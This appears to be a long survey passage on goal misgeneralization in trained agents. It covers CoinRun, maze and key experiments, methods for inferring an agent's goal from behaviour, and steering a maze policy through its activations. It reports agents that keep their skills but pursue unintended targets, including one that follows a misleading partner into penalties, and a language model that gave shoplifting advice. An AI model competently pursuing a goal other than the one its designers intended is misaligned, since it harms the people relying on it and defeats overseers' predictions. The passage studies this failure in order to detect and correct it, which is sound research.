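In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

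Some coins lie directly in the agent's path, so it collects them even if it isn't seeking them. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and a network with memory, and found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. If the coin attracts these agents at all, the effect is small.

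In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues report that their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that moved right at every step, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. Without the script as a baseline, the agent's score would suggest that it usually pursues coins. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it could come entirely from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. Testing the same agent with an invisible coin gives a better baseline than a script because the agent's skill is unchanged.

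In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin at the end of the level, so the agent never practiced standing by the wall without a coin. Armstrong and colleagues show it jumping against the wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show agents that dodge monsters, reach the end and get no reward before time runs out. Stopping the test when the agent reached the wall would have hidden this second target set, in which the agent jumps on the spot.

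The agent also doesn't reliably detect that something has changed. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had already made a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen suggest that the network doesn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agent would not register a coin in an unusual place as unfamiliar.

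### The permeable wall

In these results, the agent's goal could be to reach the end of the level, to reach the wall, or to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished among these goals by letting the agent walk through the wall.

Their training method, PPO, uses a network with two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, so it is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, called the value V(s), and is used only during training.

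Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, using 950 images from different parts of levels. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A map of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall.

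They then made the end wall permeable. An actor that sought the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, or turned back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. By the 3/n rule, 114 passes without an exception are good evidence that the agent would stop at the wall less than 3% of the time.

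The wall, which is part of the environment, therefore stopped the agent at the end of the level; the policy had not learned that endpoint. The policy contributed only the movement to the right and the skill to survive on the way. Similarly, adding ten cells to the corridor would move the always-right policy's target set from {10} to {20}. The original closed loop converges on the end of the level, although the policy does not aim for it.

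The agent had never seen the space beyond the wall, so its behaviour there could be a default response to unfamiliar images. The test also doesn't show whether some other feature would have stopped the agent further on. But it does rule out the wall as the policy's own endpoint, and it shows that a tester can't infer the policy's target from the critic. Removing the obstacle and rerunning the test is worthwhile whenever a policy stops against something solid.

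### The cheese in the corner

In Langosco and colleagues' Maze I experiment, the agent was a mouse in a randomly generated maze, and the goal was a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But location continued to guide the agents until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

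This result is surprising because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese. Going to the corner always earns the reward when the region has size 1, but with a larger region, an agent that went there and stayed would often miss the cheese, so training already penalized that behaviour. The agent could have learned to go towards the corner and then turn to the cheese once it is near, which would explain the result. This rule would earn nearly the full reward in training and still fail when the cheese was on the other side of the maze. A tester who considered only "cheese" and "corner" as possible goals would miss it.

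### Colour or shape

In Maze II, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location was not a cue to the goal. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the only route to the gem ran through the line. The training reward fits both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

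Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

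They also measured how often an agent reached an object by accident, as in CoinRun. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on the way in about 20% of mazes, so even an agent that always headed for one object would reach it first only about 80% of the time.

Of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random training seed, most still strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many agents went to the line and others to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how images are stored, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so a network can detect a yellow line through either channel, and the seed affects which one it uses. An agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line fairly well, accounting for 56% of the variation. The apparent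 preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel. Results from testing one agent may not hold for another trained by the same procedure.

The most systematic test so far suggests the opposite. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one goal and some with two different goals in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

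The two experiments used different objects, colours and image sizes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so individual results may depend on the seed. The large number of sequences makes up for some of this. The results at least show that "colour over shape" is not a general rule for networks of this kind.

Brown and Young also asked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

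P = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores for the cross and the diamond then differ by about 2, so the agent should pick the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each of these agents was trained with only one object in its maze at a time.

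Earlier goals still affected behaviour after training on later ones. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed score. Suppose this score is 4, every value starts at 0, and colour and shape always gain equally (the fitted model lets some features gain faster). The values are then as follows.

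| Training goals | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so the red ring needs only 2 more points, and "ring" gets just one of them. The trained agents showed the same pattern, in which a feature shared by both goals gained value and the new feature gained less as a result. In this simplified version, the red cross ends with a score of 5 and the red ring with 4, so the agent would choose the cross 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

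The real model was fitted only to agents with one training goal, but it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the goals predicted those choices almost as well, so order matters less than the last two rows might suggest.

### Keys and chests

In the fourth experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

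Unlike the proxies in CoinRun and Maze I, picking up keys was never equivalent to earning reward. It was a necessary step that happened more often than the reward, which may have made it easier to learn. The target is also harder to state. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which could fit many kinds of behaviour. They do not report how many spare keys an agent would pick up on an efficient route between chests, so the evidence is weaker than for CoinRun.

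Later work has found goal misgeneralization in other small environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports it in randomly generated grid worlds, under standard training with domain randomization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a less clear case, in which a policy was trained with the goal in the top right corner and lava in a fixed place. The policy is a readable decision tree, which showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. But the goal and the lava both changed position in the test environments, so an agent that failed there might have gone to the old corner or walked into the lava. Tests that moved only one of them at a time would distinguish the two failures.

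### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues' most striking example is an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from demonstrations. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

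Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent skilfully followed this partner around the obstacles, repeatedly collected penalties, and scored far below a random policy. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost much less reward.

The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following its partner. But an agent's memory changes its behavior only in ways that were rewarded during training, and following the partner had always been rewarded then.

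Another of their examples changes only the episode length. In a grid world with five monsters, five shields and five apples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the monster that hits it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so shields were useful throughout. When tested for 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. They did collect some apples, so their behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200.

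In a third example, the agent was still learning while it acted. It earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the whole grid. After that, the chance of a new tree was only one in a million per step. After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. This is a weaker example, because the agent may not have learned yet what happens to a sparse forest. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent never recovered, because an empty grid is then a fixed point whatever policy the agent learns.

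Goal misgeneralization is also different from a badly chosen reward. The policy misgeneralized only if the unintended behaviour would have earned little reward in training, since otherwise the reward was wrong. It can be hard to tell which happened. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rated that answer highly.

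Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to produce the effect, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how common it is.

### Is this ordinary shortcut learning?

Researchers have long known that neural networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. An image classifier may recognize wolves by the snow behind them. The CoinRun agent's habit of running right looks like a shortcut too, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, cite an earlier version of the CoinRun study as evidence that agents exploit shortcuts.

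Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Every type of agent scored lower on average, while people coped far better with such changes. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to locate the ball from the paddle's position. The agents perform worse if the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

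Langosco and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe goal misgeneralization as one form of the wider problem and agree that it arises because several rules fit the training data equally well. But they distinguish it from a failure of capability because the consequences differ. An incapable agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

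A Pong agent that relies on the opponent's paddle plays worse when that paddle stops moving, which is a loss of capability. The CoinRun agent keeps its skills but uses them to reach the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralization. Both agents rely on shortcuts, so goal misgeneralization is one of several possible results of learning a shortcut.

CoinRun gives less support to the claim that competence makes the consequences of a failure worse, because running past the coin and dying at the first obstacle both earn zero. The agent with the misleading partner is much better evidence, because following the partner did more harm than moving at random. The effect of competence therefore depends on what the environment contains.

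Treating goal misgeneralization as shortcut learning also raises the question of how reliable the misleading feature has to be in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that some agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools learned to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt. That habit largely disappeared only when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. The share of exceptions needed in the training data may therefore vary widely between tasks.

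## Inferring the target from behaviour

"Go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the coin" all predicted the same behaviour in CoinRun's training levels, so more of those levels could not have separated them. The predictions differed only once Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and opened the end wall. A revealed target is where runs ended in the environments tested. Calling it a goal adds a guess about where runs would end in other environments, and many such guesses can fit the same results.

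### Many goals fit the same runs

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, assumes that it is good at something, and looks for the reward that it maximizes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why the answer is never unique. All of them apply to the corridor policy that always moves right:

- A reward that is the same in every cell makes every policy optimal, including this one.
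- Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no choices. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in different units.
- Rewards that really differ can favour the same behaviour in this environment. "Always right" is the best policy if only cell 10 pays, and also if each cell pays 1 more than the cell to its left.

New environments can remove only the last kind of ambiguity. Suppose we block the way from cell 9 to cell 10 and add a switch in cell 9 that sends the agent to cell 1 or cell 10, with equal probability, and holds it there. An agent rewarded only in cell 10 should press the switch, but one whose rewards rise from 1 to 10 along the corridor should stay in cell 9, where it receives 9 per step instead of the average of 5.5 it would get by pressing the switch.

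Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely set the rules of movement needs only a small (logarithmic) number of environments to identify any non-constant reward, apart from its units. An experimenter with a fixed list of environments can repeatedly pick the one that should rule out the most candidate rewards, which comes within a logarithmic factor of the best plan. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also varies the dynamics to distinguish between plausible rewards.

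For a trained network, a tester can do something similar without calculating any rewards. The tester predicts what the agent would do under each candidate goal in each possible test, then runs the test where the predictions differ most. The table shows the cell where the agent should end up in each corridor test. "Opened" means that the agent can walk through the end wall into ten more cells.

| Test | "Go right" | "Go to the wall" | "Go to the coin" |
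|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin moved to cell 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wall opened | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin moved and wall opened | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Making both changes together separates all three candidates in one run. But if the policy then wandered, the tester wouldn't know which change had caused this, so each change is still worth testing on its own. The right candidate may also be missing from the list, and no choice of test can fix that.

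Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its actions also depend on what it has learned about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments, A and B, affect patients' outcomes and blood pressure. They construct two causal models that both fit this data but differ on what happens if another drug holds every patient's blood pressure fixed. In one model, A then succeeds in 80% of cases and B in 20%. In the other, A succeeds in 40% and B in 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases an observer can rule out at least some actions, and that this is easier if the new condition was common in training.

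### Agents and devices

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Trained policies make mistakes, so a single mistake should make a candidate goal less likely without ruling it out. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) handle this with probabilities and also allow for behaviour that has no goal.

One approach to inferring a system's goal starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we describe a system in terms of goals when this helps us predict it. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

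The method compares two explanations of a run τ. A device is a rule that picks the next action from the last action and whatever is directly in front of the system. An agent has a goal R and an error rate ε, so it takes a best action for R with probability 1 − ε. Each explanation is a mixture, or weighted average, of all its members:

- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over devices d;
- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over goals R.

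If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Among the goals, the posterior probability of R is proportional to p(τ | R) × prior(R).

Because nobody knows ε, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are k actions, only one of them is best at each step, and m of the run's T moves are mistakes. Then

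p(τ | R) = 1 / [(k − 1)ᵐ × (T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to place m mistakes among T moves.

In the corridor, a run from cell 1 to cell 10 has nine moves, with three possible actions at each. If the goal is to be in cell 10, the run contains no mistakes and has probability 1/10. If the goal is to be in cell 9, the last move is a mistake and the run has probability 1/(2 × 10 × 9) = 1/180. If all ten cells are equally likely beforehand, cell 10 has a posterior probability of about 94%. But if "the coin" is also a possible goal and the coin is in cell 10, the run is equally probable under "the coin" and "cell 10", so observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

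The same run also shows how much the inferred probability of agency depends on the prior. Averaged over the ten goals, p_agt is about 1/94. If nothing in the corridor is visible, the device explanation has to cover only one situation (moving right with a clear way ahead). The formula of Orseau and colleagues then gives p_dev = 1/55, so the probability that the policy is an agent is 37%. If the list of goals contains only the two ends of the corridor, p_agt rises to 1/20 and the same behaviour gives a probability of 73%.

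Orseau and colleagues tested the method on hand-made paths through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. They report −ln p in nats, so a lower score means a better fit, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in p. For a direct path to a balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2. For running in circles, the scores were 37.5 and 18.0. The agent explanation still won for a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation scored 92.1 with a single fixed goal, worse than the device's 64.5, but improved to 30.3 when the goal could change during the run. A tester who assumes a fixed goal could therefore wrongly conclude that a policy with two targets has none.

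### The gridworld table

Langosco and colleagues used this method to check their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires low reward and p_agt greater than p_dev. They generated four kinds of run on a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the scores in nats.

| Run | Agent | Device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position (misgeneralizing) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
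| Start moved, policy knows only one memorized path (memorizing) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy finds it (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The difference of 15.9 nats makes the misgeneralizing policy's run about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. The policy therefore counts as goal-directed, and its low reward shows that it has the wrong goal. The robust policy has similar scores, so only the reward distinguishes the two.

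The memorizing policy scores three nats better as a device than as an agent with a goal, but neither explanation did better than random guessing. The policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across its memorized path, and guessing each of four moves with equal probability gives a loss of 50 × ln 4 = 69 nats. In this row, "device" means only that no goal on the list predicted the run, not that the method found a rule behind the policy's behaviour.

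Langosco and colleagues scripted these runs, so the table shows that the method can sort clear cases, not that it works on trained networks. They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. It requires working out the best action for every candidate goal in every state the run visits. This is easy with at most 400 squares, but not in CoinRun, where a state includes the positions of moving enemies.

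Orseau and colleagues consider a more general prior that counts every computer program as a device and makes shorter programs more probable. This makes agents harder to distinguish from devices, because some programs contain a planner, and any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. That added length limits how far the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation, however long the run. One remedy is to penalize programs that take a long time to run.

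### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without devices and ask how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. For a given utility function U, they build a family of policies that pursue U with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible:

p_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

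Q(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s, allowing for equally imperfect choices later. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows they approach the best ones. With k actions per step, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p_β(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps and E is the average over runs of π.

The paper's example is a mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β also gives the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because a negative β predicts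 it perfectly, so a tester should check the sign of β to tell the two apart. Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best-fitting β halves.

MEG also works without a named goal. The tester chooses some variables, such as the agent's position, and searches for the utility function of those variables that best predicts the policy. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, widening the rewarded region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The search still found a high score, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares and a utility function that favoured only those squares predicted it well. The inferred target was therefore narrower than the reward.

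The result depends heavily on the chosen variables. If the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A high score also doesn't show whether a variable is a means or an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome.

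MEG also covers only the situations that a policy visits. On the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would get the same score, so a tester has to move the coin and recalculate MEG to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a policy's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour after such changes, but they leave this to future work.

A low score may reflect a lack of skill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a measure, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that allows for this. The measure first estimates an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities.

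A mistaken belief can also look like a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text maps of grids and asked it to walk to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but a key that opened nothing distracted the model. Although 97% of its moves were optimal, 75% of the suboptimal ones went towards the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of runs.

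Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to decode the agent's position and the goal's position from the model's internal activity. The decoded positions gave a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. If an agent walks to the wrong square, such a map can help show whether it was pursuing a different goal or had the right goal but represented its position incorrectly.

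### Scores instead of a set

If an agent goes to a ring when the alternative is a diamond, but to a cross when the alternative is a ring, a target set is too coarse to describe its behaviour, because whether the ring belongs to the set depends on what else is in the maze. Brown and Young gave each object a preference score, so for each agent 24 scores summarise the results of 276 pairings.

Brown and Young fitted the scores with the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 1 in the simpler formula given earlier equals about 174 points. To test the scores, they split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups and predicted each group using scores fitted to the other three. The 89.73% accuracy comes from this test and excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less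 than ten percentage points. The predicted share was wrong by about nine percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that the agents' choices follow a ranking, since a ranking fitted after the fact could easily have failed on new pairs. But training may explain part of the consistency. The average covers nearly 300 agents, and 190 of the agents in the study had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

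An intransitive agent would choose the cross over the ring, the ring over the diamond, and the diamond over the cross. Giving each object a fixed score can't reproduce this, because the score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. This result would mean that the choice depends on the pair, perhaps because the network responds to colour in one pair and shape in another. A tester should repeat the episodes before concluding this, since a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points after 100 episodes.

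Accidental contact can also make the scores fit badly, even if the agent's preferences are consistent. Under the 80% ceiling from the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent that always preferred the cross to the ring and the ring to the diamond would show an 80% share for the preferred object in both pairs. Those shares are odds of four to one, which together imply odds of sixteen to one for the cross over the diamond, or 94%, but the observed share would again be 80%. The scores would still rank the three objects correctly but misstate how strongly the agent prefers one to another.

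Many episodes end after 200 steps without the agent reaching either object. Brown and Young treat "no goal" as a third option with a score of zero. If the cross scores 2 and the diamond 0, their model predicts that the agent reaches the cross in e²/(e² + 1 + 1) = 79% of episodes and the diamond in 11%, and that time runs out in the rest. On average, objects scored below zero, so the agents did not pursue most of them.

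The accuracy figure also excludes episodes that time out. If an agent reaches the cross in 6 episodes out of 100 and the ring in 2, its measured preference for the cross is 75%, the same as if it had reached the cross in 75 episodes and the ring in 25. In the other 92 episodes, the agent may have been stuck, indifferent to both objects or heading somewhere else, such as a corner. The tester can check where those episodes ended and whether the agent reaches each object when that object is the only one in the maze.

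### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

A sceptic can repeat Flint's point that it is always possible to invent a ranking that fits whatever a system did. For example, a utility function that assigns 1 to each action the policy took and 0 to any other fits every run. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure of it is only a measure of how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

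Some of their examples are less of a problem than they suggest. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so moving randomly looks the same as pursuing the black hole. If both directions have the same utility, MEG's model predicts random movement at every β, and every policy correctly scores zero, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing the black hole.

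Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may play the same way. Likewise, a mouse may behave the same way whether it wants any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese it can eat now. A tester can tell any two of these goals apart with a suitable experiment, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

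We can answer the sceptic by testing each proposed goal on behaviour that wasn't used to choose it. The invented utility function fails because it gives no prediction for a maze the policy has never entered. "Go to the wall" did give a prediction about the permeable wall in CoinRun, but it was wrong, because the agent walked through the wall. MacDermott and colleagues partly guard against invented utility functions by leaving the policy's actions out of the utility function, and mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative.

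With this reply, the result still depends on the tester, who chooses the candidate goals and the tests. But a proposed goal can be wrong, which is enough for predicting where a policy will go. The tester can list goals together if they predict the same behaviour in every environment where the policy will run, but needs to list any other surviving goals separately. In CoinRun, for example, "move right" and "move away from the start" both fit the tests with moved coins and a permeable wall, because the agent always starts on the left. Starting it at the right-hand end would distinguish the two goals.

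## Finding and changing the target inside a maze-solving network

Goals that predict the same behaviour in every test may still be represented differently inside the network. A tester can look for the part of the network that represents the destination, change it, and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained.

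The policy has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which pass small filters over an image. It has no memory and chooses each move from a picture of the whole maze. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in almost every episode, but only when the cheese was in its training region, the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

### When the mouse turns off for the cheese

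The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. If the cheese doesn't lie on the route to the top-right corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a single square, the decision square. Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a rule that always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if

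- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line;
- the path from the decision square to the cheese was short;
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese was short.

The first distance mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping one of the other two left it at about 82%.

The third distance is the most surprising, because an efficient route planner would count only steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse by being visually close, even if the path to it is long. The evidence for this is thin. Path length and straight-line distance from the decision square usually rise and fall together (correlation 0.89), and dropping the straight-line distance lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and not at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The evidence that path length matters is stronger. When the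 researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

### Changing one number

Halfway through, the network represents the picture of the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high activations marked the position of the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

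To test whether these channels affect the mouse's choices, the researchers replaced the values in all eleven with the values from the same channels in another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information about the maze, since otherwise the 11% would be close to zero.

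Mini and colleagues then changed a single activation out of 32,768. Channel 55 normally has values of about 0.6 at the cheese. They set it to 5.5 at a place they chose and kept it at that value throughout the run. The mouse often walked to that place and ignored the real cheese, and it still found its way through the corridors. The policy is therefore retargetable in Flint's sense, like the corridor policy stored as a single direction.

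The control is only partial. The researchers measured it by removing the cheese and calculating the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to each square. For a route of n moves, this is the nth root of their product, so long routes don't score lower just for their length. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

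These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would follow a ten-move route without deviating in only 1.3% of runs, although it could also stray, turn back and still arrive. One of the researchers guessed, without running the statistics, that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

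Control weakens with distance from the mouse's usual route, which runs from the start to the top-right corner. The edit made the mouse more likely to reach squares at every distance from this route, but the most distant squares were the hardest to reach both before and after the edit. The measure covers only the journey, so it doesn't show whether the mouse would stay at the new endpoint.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

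Another kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a picture of a maze with cheese and on the same picture without it, both with the mouse at the start. They called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese).

While the mouse is at the start, subtracting v must give the activations for a maze without cheese, because A(with cheese) − v = A(without cheese). But v also worked when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. Across 100 mazes, subtracting v at every step reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding a random vector of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent.

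Alex Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector from two versions of the same maze, one with an extra corridor to the extreme top-right corner and one without. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse towards the corner, even in some mazes where it normally stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. At 20 times the normal strength, however, the top-right vector made the mouse's moves senseless.

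Neither vector works in reverse. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't keep it away from the corner. This is hard to explain if the vectors represent how strongly the cheese or the corner attracts the mouse.

Both vectors also depend on position. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first. A top-right vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one. Small mazes occupy the middle of the picture, so the vector may have represented a place in the picture rather than a general preference for corners.

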